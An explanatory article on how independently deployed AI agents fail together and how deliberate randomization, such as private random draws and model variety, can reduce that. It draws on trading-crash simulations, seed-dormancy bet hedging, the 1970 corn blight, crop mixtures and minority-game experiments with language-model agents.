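# Deliberate randomization to keep independently deployed AI agents from failing together

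## Why separately deployed agents fail at the same time

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing a trade, screening a job application or booking a delivery slot. Many people and companies now deploy agents independently of one another, but most of these operators get the underlying model from the same few providers. As a result, the agents can make the same mistake, or the same sensible move, at the same moment. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if the agents failed independently. Deliberate randomization adds chance or variety to the agents so that fewer of them fail together. An agent might choose at random between equally good options. Operators might also use different or separately trained models, or slightly vary the timings and thresholds of the automatic rules around their agents.

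Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how three language models from different companies (here called Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini) trade stocks. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. In every snapshot the model held 300 shares of a company, and half of the snapshots included one unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. When the report was included, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

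Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock and added agents that bought and sold as often as the real models had, each managing 300 shares for a different investor. Without agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, which they define as a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value, in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, 92% of runs crashed, and with 300 or more, every run did, whichever model the agents used. The 300 agents held 90,000 shares in total. A sale of 120,000 shares spread over ten minutes lowered the price in the same market by only 2.6%, but the market could not absorb hundreds of agents selling all their shares within one four-minute decision cycle.

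This is a simulation of a thinly traded stock, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes a lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect markets. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Retail investors have moved faster. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the broker Robinhood by September 2026.

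### Where the correlation comes from

The simplest reason separately deployed agents fail together is that they share a model. When many decision-makers rely on one model, or on models with common components, they form a monoculture, and a flaw in the model is a flaw in every agent that runs on it. Wang and Saxena tested models on two hoaxes that had moved real markets: a 2013 tweet from a hacked news-agency account and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually replying that the item needed confirmation, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90% of the time. The tweet crashed a market of 300 DeepSeek agents in every run but had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

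Models from different providers can behave alike because providers train on much of the same web text, use similar methods, and sometimes train on text that other models wrote. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports a live record of daily stock calls from three providers' models, each asked separately. In calm markets, when all three models made a call, all three calls were Buy in 97% of cases. Some of that agreement may reflect the market data that all three could see.

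Agents that have nothing else in common can still fail together if they read the same live inputs, such as a news feed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which every agent received the same eight pieces of commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, every order the agents placed moved the price toward the stock's true value. When all eight pieces claimed that the agents' estimate of the value was 25–30% too high, many agents sold a stock that was underpriced. With no other traders present, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of purely random traders.

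Automatic rules around the model can synchronize agents even when their models disagree. A stop-loss, for example, is an order that sells once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) treats such synchronized automation as a source of correlation separate from the shared model and from shared data and risk models. One of his examples is a rule that cuts a client's holdings whenever measured volatility exceeds a target.

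The last source is copying, where one agent changes its action after seeing what another did. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from the finding that language-model agents conform when they interact, which makes their answers more alike. The evidence on markets is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. The word "herding" covers both copying and similar reasoning, although they need different remedies. Hiding the agents' actions from each other may stop copying, but it does not correct a shared blind spot.

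*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of agents. It predicts that a small number of similar models will pass shared failure modes, security holes and biases to everything that runs on them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a Gradient Institute report, covers agents inside a single organisation. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents with the same or similar models all fail on one input while their agreement makes them look reliable.

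### What correlation does to an average

Suppose N agents each take an action that varies from case to case with variance σ². The action could be the number of shares an agent buys or sells, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let ρ be the pairwise correlation, meaning how strongly the actions of two agents move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The variance of the average action adds up N individual variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², and divides the sum by N²:

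Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join, because their individual deviations point in different directions and cancel. The second term doesn't depend on N, because it comes from the part of the deviation that all agents share, which averaging can't reduce. Ross and colleagues call this second term a floor.

A more intuitive version of the same result is the effective number of agents: how many fully independent agents would give the same spread of outcomes. N independent agents would have variance σ²/N, so setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above and solving gives

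N_eff = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.3, a hundred agents are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent agents. Ten agents count as 2.7 and a million as 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice when comparing two agents, caps the number at 100. For AI-run wealth management, Saurabh Kohli estimates about 2.0 effective decision-makers at today's concentration of consumer AI use, however many clients the agents serve. Adding operators does little once N is past a few times 1/ρ. The remedies are meant to lower ρ, since reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the ceiling.

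How far ρ can fall depends on where it comes from. Ross and colleagues split the part of an agent's behaviour that does not respond to the true value into three pieces, one common to its model family, one common to all agents in the same environment, and one unique to the agent. If each piece accounts for a third of the variance, two agents in the same environment have a correlation of 2/3 if they share a model family and 1/3 if they don't. Using a different model family for every agent would therefore raise the maximum number of effective agents only from 1.5 to 3, because the agents would still share an environment. Even this is optimistic about the benefit of variety, because the split treats model families as unrelated and so ignores overlap in their training data.

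### Joint failure and scattered failure

If ten agents each fail on 5% of cases, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails on a given case is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the agents are identical, both chances are 5%. The middle column below uses a simple model of correlation from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), in which all agents share one draw with probability ρ and otherwise each agent's draw is independent.

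| On a given case | Independent | ρ = 0.3 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one agent fails | 40.1% | 29.6% | 5% |
| At least two fail | 8.6% | 7.5% | 5% |
| At least three fail | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5% |
| All ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1.5% | 5% |

The expected number of failures is the same in every column. Removing correlation leaves that number unchanged, but makes it less likely that every agent fails on the same case and more likely that only some of them fail.

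Whether independence helps depends on how many agents must fail to cause harm. It helps a great deal when all of them must fail, as when ten agents check the same document and any one of them can raise the alarm. It increases the risk when a single failure is enough. If ten agents each hold a copy of the same password and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, independence raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 40%. Many cases lie in between, with damage only once some minimum number of agents fails. For ten agents with the same 5% failure rate, independence is worse than uniformity if that minimum is two and better if it is three or more.

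Pairwise correlation alone does not determine the chance of joint failure. Zhang models correlation differently, assuming that some cases are harder than others for every agent and that errors are independent given a case's difficulty. For ten agents with a 5% failure rate and ρ = 0.3, the chance of joint failure under that model is about 0.08%, roughly a twentieth of the 1.5% in the table. Estimating the chance of joint failure therefore requires counting joint failures directly. Guneet Kohli (2026) did so in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models that classified 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

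An individual operator is unlikely to notice any of this. Its own agent fails on 5% of cases in every column of the table, so ordinary testing gives the same results whether the other nine agents are copies of it or unrelated. Ross and colleagues point out that each operator also has good reason to pick the most capable model available. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is superior.

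### Three kinds of harm

Correlated behaviour hurts people in different ways, and the arithmetic above applies to each of them differently.

One harm is that the same person is rejected everywhere. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same screening agent, 5% are. Each employer makes the same number of mistakes in both cases. An applicant needs only one acceptance to get a job, so this is a one-survivor problem. Making the errors independent helps the people who would otherwise be rejected everywhere, but it means 40% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected at least once.

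Agents can crowd onto a scarce resource even when none of them makes a mistake. A hundred agents may all correctly work out that the nine o'clock slot is the best one, and most of them will then fail to get it. Game theorists call this anti-coordination, meaning that each agent does better by acting differently from most of the others. Better models do not help, because the problem comes from the agents all reaching the same correct answer.

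A synchronized shock, like the crash in the opening case, depends on the total of what the agents do within a short time. The variance formula fits this harm most directly. There is usually also a threshold, because a market, like the simulated one, can absorb simultaneous selling only up to a point before it suddenly cannot.

### How chance enters an agent

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and higher settings bring the probabilities closer together. For example, if "sell" is favoured over "hold" by 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2.

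An agent's random draws usually come from a formula whose starting number, the random seed, determines all of them. Two agents with the same model, input and seed can make the same "random" choice, which may happen when their operators both keep the same default seed. Breaking this correlation requires private randomness, a draw that only one agent sees, because a draw that all the agents see is another input they share.

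The opening case already included private randomness. Wang and Saxena ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, and their simulated agents decided separately and at staggered times. This made no difference for DeepSeek and Gemini, which sold on the headline every time. It would have made little difference at Luna's average rate either. If 400 agents each sell with probability 0.77, about 308 of them sell, give or take 8, so chance affects which agents sell but barely changes the total. Guneet Kohli's nine models likewise showed roughly the same lack of independence at both temperature settings he tried. Private randomness is more useful in a crowding problem, where the outcome depends on which agent goes where. If a hundred agents each pick one of ten equally good slots at random, about ten will end up in each.

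## How plants and crops spread risk by chance

Many desert annuals use private randomness to spread the risk of drought. An annual plant lives for one season, sets seed and dies, and a desert season may be too dry for any seedling to reproduce. If every seed sprouted at the first chance, one drought would end the plant's line. Instead, only some seeds sprout in a given year, while the rest lie dormant in the soil and may sprout in a later one. Biologists call this bet hedging, which *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (2020) defines as a strategy that reduces the variance of fitness (roughly, the number of offspring an organism leaves) but also lowers its average.

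This works even when a whole batch of seeds carries the same genes. The genes set a probability of sprouting, and chance determines which seeds sprout. In effect, all the seeds follow one policy, with a separate random draw for each seed. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (2024) points out that seeds from one plant can also sprout on different dates within the same season, which spreads the risk of a short dry spell.

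### The arithmetic of dormancy

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, derived the best share of seeds to sprout for any set of seed yields, their probabilities and the survival rate of dormant seeds. A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a sprouted seed leaves 4 seeds in a good year and 0 in a bad one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. If a share g of the seeds sprouts, each year multiplies the number of seeds by

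good year: 4g + 0.9(1 − g) = 0.9 + 3.1g

bad year: 0.9(1 − g)

The average of the two is 0.9 + 1.1g, which rises with g to a maximum of 2 when every seed sprouts. Dormancy therefore lowers the average. But Rees (1994) explains that a plant type with no dormancy, despite having the highest average growth rate, would go extinct the first time reproduction failed. A type that never sprouted would also die out, because its seeds would slowly perish in the soil.

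The average is misleading here because populations grow by multiplication. After ten years, a line whose seeds all sprout has an average of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, seeds per starting seed. But the line has died out in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, and the average comes entirely from the one case in which all ten years are good and the line has over a million seeds per starting seed.

A better guide to what usually happens is the geometric mean. Over a long period about half the years are good and half are bad, so a typical pair of years multiplies the seeds by the product of the two factors. The growth factor per year is the square root of that product:

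G = √[(0.9 + 3.1g) × 0.9(1 − g)]

If either factor is zero, G is zero too, however large the other one is. To find the share that makes G as large as possible, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

3.1/(0.9 + 3.1g) = 1/(1 − g), which gives g = 2.2/6.2, or about 0.355

At this share, the number of seeds doubles in a good year and shrinks to 58% in a bad year. One good year and one bad year together multiply the number of seeds by 1.16, or about 8% growth a year.

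| Share that sprouts | Good year | Bad year | Yearly average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ×0.90 | ×0.90 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 10% | ×1.21 | ×0.81 | 1.01 | −1% |
| 35.5% | ×2.00 | ×0.58 | 1.29 | +8% |
| 70% | ×3.07 | ×0.27 | 1.67 | −9% |
| 100% | ×4.00 | ×0 | 2.00 | extinct in the first bad year |

The best share depends heavily on how often bad years come. If only one year in ten were bad, it would be about 87%.

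The protection also depends on the seeds sprouting independently. Suppose all the seeds sprouted together with probability 0.355 and otherwise all stayed dormant. Each seed would have the same odds of sprouting as before, but the line would die out the first time the seeds sprouted in a drought, which has about an 18% chance of happening in any year. When seeds sprout independently, each drought kills close to 35.5% of a large batch.

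Private randomness therefore makes the total predictable, as it did among Wang and Saxena's simulated traders. Chance gave that market little protection because each agent was so likely to sell. If 300 agents each sold with probability 0.355, about 106 would sell, close to what the market could usually absorb. But seeds get one draw a year, and if agents drew again in every decision cycle, 89% of them would sell within five cycles, although their sales would be more spread out.

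Field evidence for bet hedging is good but incomplete. *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals* (2016) describes an experiment that exposed seeds of eight species to many combinations of summer weather, germination conditions and dates. Many living seeds did not sprout under any combination, and usually fewer than half sprouted. Dormancy alone doesn't prove that plants are hedging, since the seeds might have needed some trigger that the experiment lacked. A stronger test is whether plants that face more risk keep more of their seeds dormant. In 22 years of records on ten species of desert annuals, the species with the most variable reproductive success had the smallest share of seeds sprout. The fit is worse within a single species, the Californian wildflower *Clarkia xantiana*. Even with 15 years of data, models of bet hedging did not accurately predict how the share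 of seeds that sprouted differed among 20 populations.

### One shared trait in the corn crop

Farmers can spread risk by planting different varieties. The American corn crop of 1970 is the standard example of what can go wrong when their crops are too alike. To produce hybrid seed, companies cross two inbred lines and must keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. They can do this by pulling off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand, but by 1970 most companies avoided this work by using Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that leaves a plant without working pollen. Corn inherits its cytoplasm, the material in a cell outside the nucleus, from the mother plant, so the trait passed into most of the seed that farmers bought. In *When the Corn Died*, Shike interviewed a former researcher at the seed company Pioneer, who put the share of seed with the trait at about 80%.

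A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was especially destructive to corn with this cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that scientists found the strain in the Philippines in 1961 and that it reached the Corn Belt in 1969. In 1970 it destroyed 15% of the American crop, at a cost of $1.0 billion. Shike estimates the loss at 25%.

The crop had looked diverse because companies bred many different hybrids from many inbred lines, but Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, warned in the spring of 1970 that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that crops can be genetically quite dissimilar and still be vulnerable together if they share one trait, often governed by a single gene. Shike describes an exception from that summer,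 a new hybrid that Pioneer had not yet converted to the Texas cytoplasm. Fifteen acres of it in Indiana stood out so clearly that farmers came from all over to look. The number of varieties, or of AI models, is therefore a poor measure of protection, because protection depends on whether they differ in the part that fails.

Breeders and seed companies have taken much of the blame for the epidemic. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) argue that it was an unlucky result of a useful advance rather than a grievous error. The timing partly supports them, because Hooker noticed symptoms only in the fall of 1969, when the next year's seed was already in storage. The timing of the strain's arrival may have been bad luck, but it damaged so much of the crop at once because the plants shared the same cytoplasm.

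The epidemic lasted only one year, largely because seed companies could go back to removing tassels and had enough resistant or partly resistant seed in stock to plant about half a crop in 1971. The problem was over by the 1972 planting season, but the recovery was expensive and relied on seed that happened to be available. The National Research Council notes that farmers generally don't worry about vulnerability until production suffers, and that many developing countries may not have replacement varieties ready.

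### What mixing varieties achieves

The best-known success of mixed planting is a large two-year trial that Zhu and colleagues ran in Yunnan, in southwestern China, and published in 2000. Farmers there grow a tall, valuable glutinous rice that is highly susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. In the trial, they planted rows of it between several rows of a short hybrid that resists blast. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that blast was 94% less severe in the interplanted glutinous rice than in glutinous rice grown alone, and that yields were 89% higher. By the end of the trial, the farmers had stopped using fungicides.

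The 89% applies only to the susceptible variety, and disease control may not explain all of it. According to a summary by ECHOcommunity, an agricultural development network, the researchers thought the tall plants might also have benefited from catching more light. Some other pairs of varieties they tested did not control blast at all. The method also suited local conditions, because farmers who harvest by hand can easily keep the two kinds of grain apart.

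Most mixtures have a much smaller effect. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018), in *Cultivar mixtures*, combined 91 studies with more than 3,600 observations and found that mixtures yielded 2.2% more than the same varieties grown separately. Results vary widely. In an analysis of wheat and barley mixtures that the European Commission summarises, the effect ranged from a 30% loss to a 100% gain, with an average gain of at least 2.7%. *Mix and manage* (2024) reports a three-year trial of wheat exposed to a related blast disease, in which unsprayed mixtures ranged from 24% worse to 27% better than their components and averaged 2% better. *From cultivar mixtures to allelic mixtures* (2022) concludes from such variation that mixing varieties at random does not seem to be enough. The Yunnan farmers chose a particular pair and planted it in a regular pattern, so their success is evidence for well-chosen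 variety but provides little evidence about random mixing.

Spreading risk is one of two ways that mixing varieties can help a crop. Varieties respond differently to a dry spring or a hot summer, so a poor year for one may be a decent year for another. *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time through asynchrony and complementarity* (Su, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a seven-year maize trial in northwestern China and attributes the steadier yields of mixtures partly to the varieties' yields rising and falling at different times. In the variance formula, this corresponds to a lower ρ between varieties. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* reports trials at three sites in which three-variety mixtures yielded about as much as the best single varieties and varied less.

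Mixing varieties also slows a disease that passes between neighbours. Suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects 1.8 others on average, so the disease spreads. If half the neighbours are fully resistant and the spores land on all of them equally, each infected plant infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak dies away. *Modelling the effectiveness of Integrated Pest Management strategies* (2025) represents variety mixtures as a lower chance that infection passes from one plant to the next. Spreading risk alone doesn't change the expected number of failures, but slowing transmission reduces it, which is why disease trials can produce gains as large as Yunnan's.

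AI agents that all misread the same false headline fail from a shared cause, like corn plants in a drought, rather than by infecting one another. Replacing half of them with agents that read it correctly halves the number of mistakes but doesn't protect the remaining half. The rice result better fits failures that spread from agent to agent, such as when agents copy each other or when one stop-loss sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next. In those cases, a few agents that don't react can shield others.

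### From one lineage to many owners

The case for trading some average return for safety depends on losses that multiply. An investment fund that loses half its money has to double what remains to recover, so the geometric mean is the right guide to its long-run growth. Losses from many other failures add rather than multiply. An employer that wrongly rejects 50 applicants in January does not start February with a smaller pool as a result, so compounding would not later make up for a hiring policy with a worse average. Any case for randomizing in hiring has to rest on how the errors are distributed among applicants.

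Choosing the right amount of randomness is also harder for operators. Natural selection has had many generations of weather in which to adjust the share of seeds that sprout each year, but operators have only short records of rare shocks. In the seed example, someone who believed that one year in ten was bad, when half were, would have 87% of seeds sprout each year, and the line would shrink quickly.

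In another respect, agents have an advantage over seeds. A drought comes regardless of how many seeds sprout, so dormancy can only limit the damage. But a crash caused by agents selling together may never happen if few enough of them sell.

Seeds and AI agents differ most in who gains from the randomization. A sprouted seed in the example leaves an average of 2 seeds and a dormant one 0.9, so a seed that stays dormant forgoes more than half of its expected offspring for that year. Selection can still favour dormancy because the siblings that sprout carry and spread the same genes, including those behind dormancy. AI operators are separate owners, so if a random draw makes one operator's agent pass up a good trade, other operators may keep the profit and owe it nothing. The biology applies more directly to a single company that runs a thousand agents with its own money, since the company can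 offset some agents' losses with others' gains. A farmer who mixes varieties in one field also keeps the benefit, but when a farmer plants a lower-yielding variety to make the region's crop less uniform, most of the benefit goes to the neighbours.

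## Random choice when agents compete for limited capacity

An agent that avoids a crowd can benefit itself, unlike a dormant seed, which gives up offspring for the benefit of its siblings. Operators whose agents compete for limited capacity, such as charging points or computing time, therefore have a selfish reason to want their agents to behave differently from their competitors'. However, if the agents all reason the same way, they will also use the same reasoning to decide how to differ from each other.

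### The bar problem and the minority game

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes this problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

Suppose all 100 people forecast attendance with the same rule. If the forecast is below 60, everyone goes, and if it is above 60, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong either way. For example, if everyone expected last week's attendance to repeat, the bar would alternate between full and empty. Any shared rule, however sophisticated, fails in this way if it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always produces the same decision.

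Arthur avoided the problem in his simulation by giving people different rules. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful. Everyone then followed whichever of their own rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, although no one chose randomly after the rules were assigned. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules.

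*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, by Challet and Zhang, reduced the El Farol bar problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose side A or side B and those on the less crowded side win. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win, so a split of 300 to 701 wastes 200 winning places. Each player had a few randomly drawn rules for predicting the winning side from the recent record. In one version, the worst player was repeatedly replaced with an exact copy of the best one. Once these copies filled the population, Challet and Zhang saw "tremendous waste". *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) later showed that results about the minority game carry over to the bar problem.

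Coin flips are the usual benchmark for the minority game. If 1,001 players each flip a fair coin, the two sides typically differ by a few dozen players and about 488 players win, 12 fewer than the maximum of 500. If the players all follow the same rule without randomness, they all choose the same side and nobody wins.

### Requesting a place with the right probability

A shared rule can work if it includes a private random draw. If N agents compete for C places, each can request one with probability C/N, so that requests average C. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used this rule as a baseline for judging language models and calculated how often it leads to overload, meaning more requests than places.

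With three agents and one place, each agent requests the place with probability 1/3. The chance of no requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance of exactly one is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, is the chance of overload. With four agents and two places, each agent requests a place with probability 1/2. The chance that exactly three agents request a place is 4/16, and the chance that all four do is 1/16, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%.

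The draws must be independent, as the seeds must be. If the three agents shared one draw, they would overload the single place a third of the time and leave it empty otherwise, so no agent would ever get it.

With more agents, overload at C/N becomes more frequent but less severe relative to capacity. If 100 people each go to a bar with 60 places with probability 0.6, more than 60 arrive on 46% of nights, but attendance usually stays within about five of 60. To make overload rare, operators or the venue would have to leave some places empty. At a probability of 0.5, overload falls to 1.8% of nights, and ten places go unused on average. This margin also depends on people choosing independently. A pairwise correlation of 0.1 between their choices would more than triple the typical deviation from average attendance and raise the overload rate to roughly a quarter of nights.

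The C/N rule is good for the system, but an individual agent may gain by breaking it. In Mori and Johnson's game, an agent scores +1 for requesting a place when there is no overload or for staying out when there is one, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three agents compete for one place, and two of them request it with probability 1/3. The third agent scores +1 with probability 4/9 if it requests the place, because both others must stay out, and with probability 1/9 if it stays out, because both others must request it. Self-interested agents would therefore request the place more often, until the two options were equally good at a request probability of 1/2. The overload rate would then be 50%. If overload harms others besides the agents involved, the operators' interests alone will not keep the request probability at C/N.

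### Language models in the bar problem

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with 154 agents in all, in which groups of three or four competed for one or two places over 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the number of players and places and saw recent attendance. When the experiments compared model sizes, using four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, against 31.25% for random choice. The larger models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which are now old.

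The gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that capability makes crowding worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness, either of which might explain part of the gap. They report no confidence intervals. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and two places, an overload takes at least three requests, so a 72.5% overload rate means that agents made requests during an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs of larger models in a group that averaged only 21%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs.

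The personality prompts had a much larger effect than model size. When three agents competed for one place, those told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as the random baseline. The overload rate was 81% for agents told that patterns repeat and 89% for optimists. It was 70% for agents told to do the opposite of what most people would do, presumably because they all tried to be contrary in the same way.

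A shared tendency to make requests too often would be enough to explain these overload rates, though Mori and Johnson attribute them mainly to similar reasoning that synchronizes the agents. Four independent agents would produce a 72.5% overload rate if each made a request 74% of the time. In the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their requests were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. A program that made requests at the C/N rate would correct the excess, whereas adding some noise to an agent's existing choices might leave most of it in place.

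The failures were also unevenly distributed among the agents. Nearly half of the 154 agents belonged to a group that requested a place in about 85% of rounds and rarely got one. Another quarter seldom requested one, and their longest waits for a place averaged 73.5 rounds. None of the groups that Mori and Johnson identified behaved like the random baseline.

Agents that could talk to each other did somewhat better in a different version of the problem. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable at 12 visitors. In ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12. These agents could see whether the bar was comfortable and leave if it wasn't, which is impossible when all agents must commit at the same moment.

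### When competitors run the same model

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied how much the best model is worth once many competitors have it. Their agents play the minority game, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A share f of the agents are frontier agents, which run a stronger model, and the rest are secondary agents, which run a weaker one.

In their mathematical analysis, the secondary agents are slightly predictable. Given the recent history, each chooses a particular side with probability ½ + ε. Frontier agents recognise this and choose the opposite side with probability q. On average, each secondary agent adds 2ε to the side it leans toward, because it picks that side with probability ½ + ε and the other with probability ½ − ε. Each frontier agent likewise adds 2q − 1 to the opposite side. The two groups balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which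 gives a threshold share of

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For example, let ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, so that f* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In a population of 100, the 75 secondary agents split 45 to 30 and the 25 frontier agents split 5 to 20 in the opposite direction, which puts 50 agents on each side. With fewer frontier agents, the side they favour stays less crowded and they usually win, but with more, their own choices make it the more crowded side.

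Chong and colleagues derive two benchmarks for outcomes above the threshold. In the herding benchmark, every frontier agent keeps following the same rule. With 50 agents of each type, the secondary agents split 30 to 20 and the frontier agents split 10 to 40, so the side that frontier agents favour has 60 agents and loses. On average, a frontier agent loses 0.6 per round and a secondary agent wins 0.2. In a very large population, the frontier agents' lead over the secondary agents drops from +0.8 to −0.8 at the threshold. A more reliable model makes the loss larger because its users choose the same side more consistently.

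In the sharing benchmark, the frontier agents split between the two sides as well as they can. At a frontier share of one half, the less crowded side has room for 30 of them beside the 20 secondary agents already there. Those 30 win and the other 20 lose, for an average of +0.2 per frontier agent. In general, each frontier agent earns 2ε(1 − f)/f on average, and its lead over a secondary agent is 2ε/f. Neither formula contains q, so above the threshold a more capable model no longer raises the best possible result.

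Private randomness can turn herding into sharing. Suppose each frontier agent replaces its choice with a fair coin flip with probability r. The group's pull toward its favoured side falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1), and the two groups balance when r equals

r*(f) = 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f]

At a rate just above r*, the favoured side stays slightly less crowded and the frontier agents do about as well as in the sharing benchmark. With the same values of ε and q, r* is 0.67 when the share is one half and 0.96 when it is nine tenths. The table below gives a frontier agent's average score per round in a very large population.

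| Share of frontier agents | No coin flips | Coin flip for half of choices | r* | Coin flips just above r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.60 | +0.30 | none needed | +0.60 |
| 30% | −0.60 | +0.30 | 0.22 | +0.47 |
| 50% | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.67 | +0.20 |
| 90% | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.96 | +0.02 |

The third column shows why a fixed rate of randomization is not enough. Flipping a coin for half of all choices halves the group's net demand for the side it favours, which raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. Above 40%, frontier agents still crowd that side and lose, but half as much as before. Below 25%, the coin flips halve their winnings without preventing any loss. Only a rate that rises with adoption avoids the loss at every share.

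Even a well-tuned rate gains frontier agents little once adoption is nearly universal. When the two sides are almost equal, wins and losses across the population cancel out, so frontier agents can win only what secondary agents lose, which is 0.2 per secondary agent per round. When frontier agents make up half the population, each can win the losses of one secondary agent, but when they make up nine tenths, nine of them share those losses. Each frontier agent then scores only about 0.02 per round, although this is still 0.22 more than a secondary agent scores.

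An operator would also need to know what share of its competitors use the same model, and would need the other frontier operators to randomize too. At a rate just above r*, the less crowded side is still predictable. If half of the competitors use the same model, an agent that skipped its coin flips would therefore earn 0.6 per round instead of 0.2. If enough operators let their agents do this, the herding would return.

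### A test with 11 agents

Chong and colleagues ran a pilot of this game with 11 agents. The frontier agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the secondary agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent received the last three winning sides, along with its own choices and scores, but no information about which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50. Each combination of frontier agents and randomness setting had only one to three runs, each with its own random seed.

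A single frontier agent did better than the secondary agents by 0.11 per round. This lead disappeared with two or three frontier agents (−0.02 and −0.04, respectively), and six frontier agents trailed by 0.33. For six frontier agents, the sharing benchmark predicts a lead of 0.36 and the herding benchmark predicts a deficit of 0.30, so the pilot result clearly supports the herding benchmark.

It is less certain how well the frontier model predicted its opponents' choices. The lead of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. Six of the 11 agents also form a majority on whichever side they choose together, so they would lose by following any shared rule, even one that ignored the secondary agents. Chong and colleagues calculate that such a rule would produce a deficit of 0.28, close to the one they measured. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, near the predicted 0.14, but with a pilot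 this small the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

Eleven agents flipping fair coins would each lose about 0.25 per round on average, because the larger side always loses. The agents lost about the same amount, 0.26, when all 11 used the weaker model, but they lost 0.40 when all 11 used the stronger one.

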